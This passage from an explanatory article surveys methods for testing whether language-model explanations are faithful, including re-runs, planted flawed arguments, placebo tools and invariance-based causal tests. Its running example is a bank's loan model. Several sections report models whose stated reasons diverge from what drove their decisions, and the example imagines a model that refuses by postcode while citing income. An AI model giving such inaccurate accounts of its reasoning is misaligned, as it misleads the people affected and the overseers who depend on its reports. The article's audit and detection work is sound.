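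Training can widen this gap. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer responses that followed the edited checklists. On fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and its agreement with its own checklists rose from 0.72 to 0.93, but the share of cases in which it agreed both before and after the edit went from 0.31 to 0.29. Measuring only agreement with the original checklists would have shown a large improvement, even though the verdicts were no more responsive to a changed checklist. On the other three tasks, the same training raised agreement under editing.

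### Unable to compute, or not relying on the rubric?

A model can fail the edited case because it ignores the rubric, or because it tries to follow the rubric and miscounts. To separate these causes, Somov and colleagues had eight models pass their lists of true and false marks to a program that computed the grade. The gap between agreement before the edit and agreement both before and after the edit then fell below 0.03 in most cases. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was difficulty with the computation.

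That explanation fits small models that have trouble adding up a rubric, but not the larger Qwen models on Python programs, which could run the code well enough to get the original answers right. The larger models ignored the edited trace until they had to pass it to the tool, and Somov and colleagues accept that these models were bypassing the trace.

The tool version is also a much easier test, because a model passes by copying the edited list into the right place. This shows that the model can read the list, but not that it would rely on the list if it made the decision itself. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting gap for Qwen3-8B on fact-checking is 0.63 in this comparison but 0.41 in the main results.

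The tool suggests a practical design for the bank. The model could fill in a checklist, and an ordinary program could approve or refuse the loan from the ticks alone, so the checklist would determine the decision. But the bank would still have to find out why the model ticked "income insufficient", because the postcode could influence that tick just as it influenced the original refusal.

### Planting a flawed argument

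*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) compared self-consistency with the effect of an intervention on 12 open reasoning models. Its 7,186 problems range from mathematics and code to legal questions and paper reviews. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers inserted this argument at the start of the tested model's private reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the argument contradicted the conclusion the model had reached without it.

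A model passed as faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

- Without the planted argument, its reasoning, explanation and answer supported the same conclusion, or it justified any change of mind.
- The same was true with the planted argument, which the model had to accept or explicitly correct.
- The planted argument changed the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

About half of the cases (49.7%) failed. For two of the stronger models, the paper reports results on the first condition separately. Qwen3-32B met that condition 99% of the time but met all three only 73.3% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 met the first condition 93% of the time and all three 56.5% of the time. Checking only the models' ordinary outputs would therefore have caught just about 3% of Qwen3-32B's failures and 17% of the Llama model's.

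"Consistency" in this study means agreement within a single output. The researchers ran all the models at temperature 0 and did not measure whether explanations stayed the same across runs. The results show that an explanation can be coherent even when the reasoning it accompanies fails the test, but coherence within an output is a different check from the one the bank proposed.

The third condition also makes some failures hard to blame on the model. If a model spots the planted error, explains it and returns to its original answer, the published formula counts this as a failure because the argument did not change the answer. Most people would want a model to do this. This scoring rule may partly explain why the scores were lowest on code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), where an error is easiest to prove.

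A smaller test on commercial models shows that the result can depend heavily on how researchers plant the argument. On mathematics problems without a planted argument, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were almost equally consistent, at 99.8% and 98.5%. With a planted argument, Claude passed 86.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 13.3%. But users can't write into these models' private reasoning, so the researchers had to present the argument as an earlier message in the conversation. GPT-5.1 often treated it as the user's work and criticised it, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it follows its own reasoning.

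## What are stability checks good for?

A bank that re-runs a refused application a hundred times may learn that it shouldn't rely on the model's explanation at all. This check is useful and takes little work, but it won't show whether income or postcode caused the refusal.

### Rejecting a poor report

Suppose the model answers "Refuse" to the same application on all 100 runs, in one word and without reasoning first, but then names income as the main reason in 50 runs, employment in 30 and debt in 20. The network computes the same probability of refusal each time, so each factor's effect on that probability is also the same. At most one factor can have had the largest effect, so at most half of the explanations are right. All of them could be wrong, because the postcode might have had the largest effect.

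This argument fails when different explanations can all be true. Model C refuses anyone with a low income and anyone from certain postcodes. If it cites income in half of its explanations and the postcode in the other half, many pairs of explanations have nothing in common, yet each one is true, though incomplete. The bank can check for this by asking the model for every reason instead of one. If the model was sampling from several true reasons, the full lists should mostly agree. Faithful explanations may also vary when a model reasons before it decides, because different reasoning can lead to the same refusal.

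Statisticians use stability as a similar minimum requirement. Yu (2013), in *Stability*, argued that a reproducible result must at least hold up under "reasonable" changes to the data and the model. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, turned this into a procedure in which the analyst specifies a target, a set of perturbations and a metric. In the loan example, the target could be the cited factors, the perturbations could be re-runs and paraphrases, and the metric could be the share of runs that cite each factor. The analyst has to justify the choice of perturbations, because stability under trivial changes is weak evidence that a result is reliable.

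Yu and Kumbier combine stability with what they call a reality check. Analysts first discard models that predict new data poorly, then ask which conclusions the remaining models share. The bank could likewise discard explanations that wrongly predict the effect of editing the form, then check how stable the others are. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, similarly recommend that chatbot users reword the prompt and try several systems, but also check the output against trusted outside sources every time. They compare the approach to combining doctors' opinions, which works only if the doctors are good.

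### A placebo for self-reports

The bank could also ask the model how confident it is in its explanation. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju call this verbalised uncertainty and distinguish it from probing uncertainty, which they measure with perturbations. But stated confidence is also a self-report, and models' self-reports can change for irrelevant reasons.

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every submission with a new demand. With each tool call, the model had to rate its state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Some runs included a tool that did nothing but was described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state. Other runs included a status check with a neutral description.

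Ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after a model used the fake reset. After the status check, they fell by 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model. None of the 200 runs completed the task, so the models had no progress to report. The tool's description seems to have mattered most, because ratings still fell by 1.29 points when the tool kept its description but gave a plain response. In a further test, Szeider told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. The drop persisted in Gemini and Grok, while Opus stopped using the tool.

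The models chose when to use each tool, so they may have used the reset when their ratings were high and likely to fall anyway. The status check controls for this only partly, since Opus used it only 10 times and Gemini 11 times. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the two tools wasn't statistically significant. Szeider also accepts that the ratings could be accurate. The tool's description might have changed something inside the model, just as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. Whether or not the ratings are accurate, they are poor evidence of how the task is going.

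This study tested reports of a state, not reasons for a decision, but the bank could adapt the design by adding a line to the application, such as "This form has passed a formatting check", and comparing many runs with and without it. If the probability of refusal stays the same while the stated reasons shift from debt to income, the explanations probably depend on something other than what drove the decision. Passing the test would mean much less, because a program that attaches "income too low" to every refusal would also pass. Szeider calls this kind of invariance necessary but not sufficient.

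### Estimating whether an answer is right

Researchers also use agreement among repeated answers to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* found that as few as three to five samples noticeably improve these estimates, and that the estimates for large models are much better when the models write explanations before answering.

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, use the explanations themselves. For a multiple-choice question q, their method has four steps:

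1. The model writes N explanations, e₁ to e_N.
2. For each one, the model estimates the probability ρₙ that the explanation follows logically from the question.
3. The model reads the question together with each explanation and gives a probability for every answer.
4. The researchers average those probabilities, giving more weight to explanations with a higher ρₙ.

The confidence in answer a is therefore

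p̂(a | q) = Σₙ ρₙ p(a | q, eₙ) / Σₙ ρₙ.

Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and lead to answer (A) with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20. The confidence in (A) is 1.595/2.0, or about 0.80, compared with 0.67 if all three counted equally.

Becker and Soatto call an explanation stable if it is logically sound and determines the answer. They don't compare the explanations with one another, so their score doesn't measure whether a model repeats its reasons. Five quite different explanations can produce a score near 1 if they all lead to answer (A).

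They tested the method on five sets of questions, with five explanations per question. For GPT-4 Turbo, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one 85.9% of the time on average, compared with 80.1% when the score was the share of sampled answers that agreed. For GPT-3.5 the improvement was small, from 78.9% to 80.0%. The method's scores were no more accurate as probabilities. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.139 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.189 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.137 and 0.150 for the agreement scores.

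The logical check in step 2 may add little. In a separate comparison on GPT-3.5, the method averaged 80.5% without the weights and 81.1% with them. Even this small gain depends on the law questions, where the full method's figure matches the figure for a version that used a different prompt.

Stability checks miss systematic errors because every number in the formula comes from the same model. If the model has learned something false, it can write five explanations that rely on it, rate them all as sound and reach the same wrong answer each time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats across samples and found that they are as common in larger models, or more common. Four common detection methods all performed poorly on these errors. A detector that also used a second model did better, presumably because the second model didn't share all of the first one's mistakes.

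A confident answer can also have a false explanation. Model B bases its refusals on postcode, so it will still refuse after reading "income too low", and its refusal would score near 1. Model A's refusal, which is based on income, would also score near 1.

### Measuring the noise

Re-runs and paraphrases also supply the noise baseline that a causal test needs. Lin gives the example of a study that lacked one and reported human-like moral preferences in GPT models. Other researchers later reversed many of those preferences by changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

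Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated an earlier study of racial disparities in models' recommendations for treating pain. Five demographic effects were statistically significant, but for four of them, a harmless change to the prompt also had a significant effect.

Consistent decisions also let causal tests use fewer runs. Suppose the bank edits a form and gets three approvals in three runs. If the model refuses the original form in 99% of runs, random sampling alone would produce three approvals about once in a million attempts. If it refuses the original in only 60% of runs, sampling alone would produce them 6.4% of the time. This benefit depends on consistent answers, so a bank can get it even if the model's explanations vary widely.

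### When stability identifies a cause

Stability can be evidence of causation if conditions change and the relation between a factor and the decision doesn't. Yu and Kumbier point out that many assumptions in causal inference are already assumptions about stability. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method for finding causes:

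1. Collect data under at least two sets of conditions, called environments.
2. For every set of factors, including the empty set, test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all environments. Reject the set if it isn't.
3. Name as causes only the factors that appear in every set that survives.

The method works because the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way whatever happens to everything else. The complete set of direct causes, S*, should therefore survive the tests, and any factor common to all the surviving sets must belong to it. If each test wrongly rejects a true set at most 5% of the time, the factors the method names, Ŝ, satisfy

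P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 0.95.

So the method names a false cause at most 5% of the time, although it may miss real ones.

In the loan example, suppose the bank has records of two groups of 100 applicants. In the first group, half have low incomes and half live in the listed postcodes, and the two mostly go together: 40 applicants have both. In the second, 40 have low incomes and 75 live in listed postcodes, with no relation between the two. These are the shares that each model refuses:

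| Applicants | Model A, first group | Model A, second group | Model B, first group | Model B, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Low income | 100% | 100% | 80% | 75% |
| Higher income | 0% | 0% | 20% | 75% |
| Listed postcode | 80% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlisted postcode | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

For model A, the overall refusal rate changes, so the empty set fails. The relation between refusals and the postcode also changes, so the postcode alone fails, but the relation with income stays the same. The remaining sets are income alone and income with the postcode. Only income appears in both, so the method identifies income. The same steps identify the postcode for model B. The bank gets both results without editing any forms or reading any explanations.

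However many times the bank re-runs one application, it gets a single environment in which no factor varies. Peters and colleagues show that their method then names no causes, because the empty set always passes its test. Changing conditions doesn't help if the changes don't affect the relevant factor. If only the postcodes had differed between the groups, model A would have refused 50% of both, and the method could not have identified income. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can identify every direct cause if a separate intervention shifts each candidate cause.

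The conclusion also depends on two assumptions about the data. First, the decision rule must be the same in both groups, so updating the model between them could ruin the comparison. Second, in the basic version of the method, no unrecorded factor can influence both the decision and the recorded factors. The bank can meet the second assumption more easily than most researchers because it can record everything the model reads. The bank would need an extension of the method for yes-or-no decisions, such as one based on logistic regression.

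This approach is most useful to an outside auditor who has only past decisions. The bank can edit the forms itself, which is simpler and doesn't depend on conditions happening to change in a helpful way.

### Reasoning that transfers to similar cases

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, apply invariance to written reasoning to select good worked examples for a model's prompt. The usual rule is to keep any reasoning that reaches the correct answer, but this also keeps rationalisations written to fit an answer the model had already reached. Their method turns the reasoning into a short program and runs it with the values from similar problems, usually three. They keep the reasoning only if the program gets enough of those problems right.

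With Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on the hardest set of altered maths problems from 58.1% to 65.3%, although it kept only 57% of the candidate examples instead of 93%. On ordinary problems of the same kind, the gain was 0.2 percentage points, within the method's random variation.

The test is good at finding reasoning that works, but a program does the calculation, so the result doesn't show that the model used the same steps. For example, the school method of carrying the 1 would work perfectly on new sums, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add in a different way.

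Ye and colleagues describe transfer as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It can rule out a memorised answer, but not an influence that affects all the similar cases in the same way. If every similar loan application also came from a listed postcode, the rule "refuse anyone who earns less than 30,000" could match all of model B's refusals. Even "necessary" seems too strong. The test compares the program's results with the correct answers, so an accurate account of a bad method, such as always choosing the first option, would fail.

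### An audit of one refusal

The bank can combine re-runs, paraphrases and edits to check a single decision. Suppose the model refuses another applicant, and the bank wants to know whether improving each cited factor would have made a refusal less likely. Before it starts, it chooses a realistic new value for each factor. It then runs the model 110 times:

1. Run the original application ten times, recording each decision and the cited factors.
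2. Take the five factors that the explanations cite most often.
3. For each factor, change its value and run the edited application ten times.
4. For each factor, also run a size-matched paraphrase ten times.

The bank should test at the temperature it normally uses and, ideally, try several wordings of each edit and paraphrase. At temperature 0 it needs ten different wordings, because repeating the same wording adds almost no information.

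Suppose the model refuses the original application in nine of the ten runs, and the rest of the audit gives these results:

| Factor | Original runs that cite it | Refusals after the edit | Refusals after the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Employment | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Debt | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Credit history | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
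| Loan size | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Debt made a difference. The gap between two refusals and nine has a p-value of about .005 by Fisher's exact test, below the .01 the bank should require when it tests five factors. The bank can tell the applicant that the lower debt in the edited form would have made a refusal much less likely. It can't say that debt was the only cause, that the model weighed debt against income, or that debt matters for other applicants.

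Income is the most stable reason, but changing it has no visible effect on the refusal rate. If the edit had lowered that rate to 50%, we would see nine or more refusals in ten runs only about 1% of the time, so a large effect is unlikely, though a fall to 70% remains possible. The bank shouldn't give income as something the applicant could fix. Before it calls the reason false, it should also change income together with other factors, because either income or another factor might have been enough on its own for a refusal. The same applies to employment.

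Testing the effect of credit history takes more runs. The difference between five refusals and eight could easily be chance, but if the true refusal rates are 50% and 80%, forty runs of each version would put the difference about three standard errors from zero.

For loan size, the paraphrase lowered refusals almost as much as the edit did. The model seems to be reacting to the wording of that line, so the bank can't attribute the drop in refusals to the size of the loan. The bank should try other paraphrases and check that this one didn't change the meaning.

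If the model had refused the original application five times and approved it five times, the bank would have learned, before making any edits, that another run could easily have approved the loan. An explanation that presented the refusal as settled would then be misleading, whichever factors it cited.

### Causes the explanation never cited

None of the 110 runs changes the postcode, so the audit can't detect its influence. The bank can look for uncited causes by keeping the five cited factors and replacing everything else on the form with details from an approved application. If refusals fall well below the rate for a matched paraphrase, at least one uncited detail affected the decision. With 15 other fields, the bank can find a single responsible field in about four rounds by replacing half of the remaining candidates each time. This search can fail when two fields matter only in combination,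 so the bank should also test the postcode and other sensitive fields directly.

The bank can also make the opposite edit, changing all five cited factors to values from an approved application and leaving the rest alone. If the model still refuses, something the explanations never cited is enough to sustain the refusal. If the model approves, an uncited factor may still have contributed to the original refusal. For example, the model might refuse people with high debts only in certain postcodes.

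Past decisions can also show that a list of reasons is incomplete. If the cited factors were the only causes and the model hadn't changed, it would refuse applicants with the same values for those factors at the same rate in every group. Model B refused 20% of higher-income applicants in one group and 75% in the other, so income can't be the whole explanation. For influences that aren't fields on the form, such as the phrasing of a cover letter, the bank could use an automated agent like the one Karvonen and colleagues built.

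A wide search will produce false alarms. If the bank tests 15 irrelevant fields separately at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 54%. Yu and Kumbier recommend using separate data to test findings from a search, and the bank can get that data by running the model again to retest any factor it finds.
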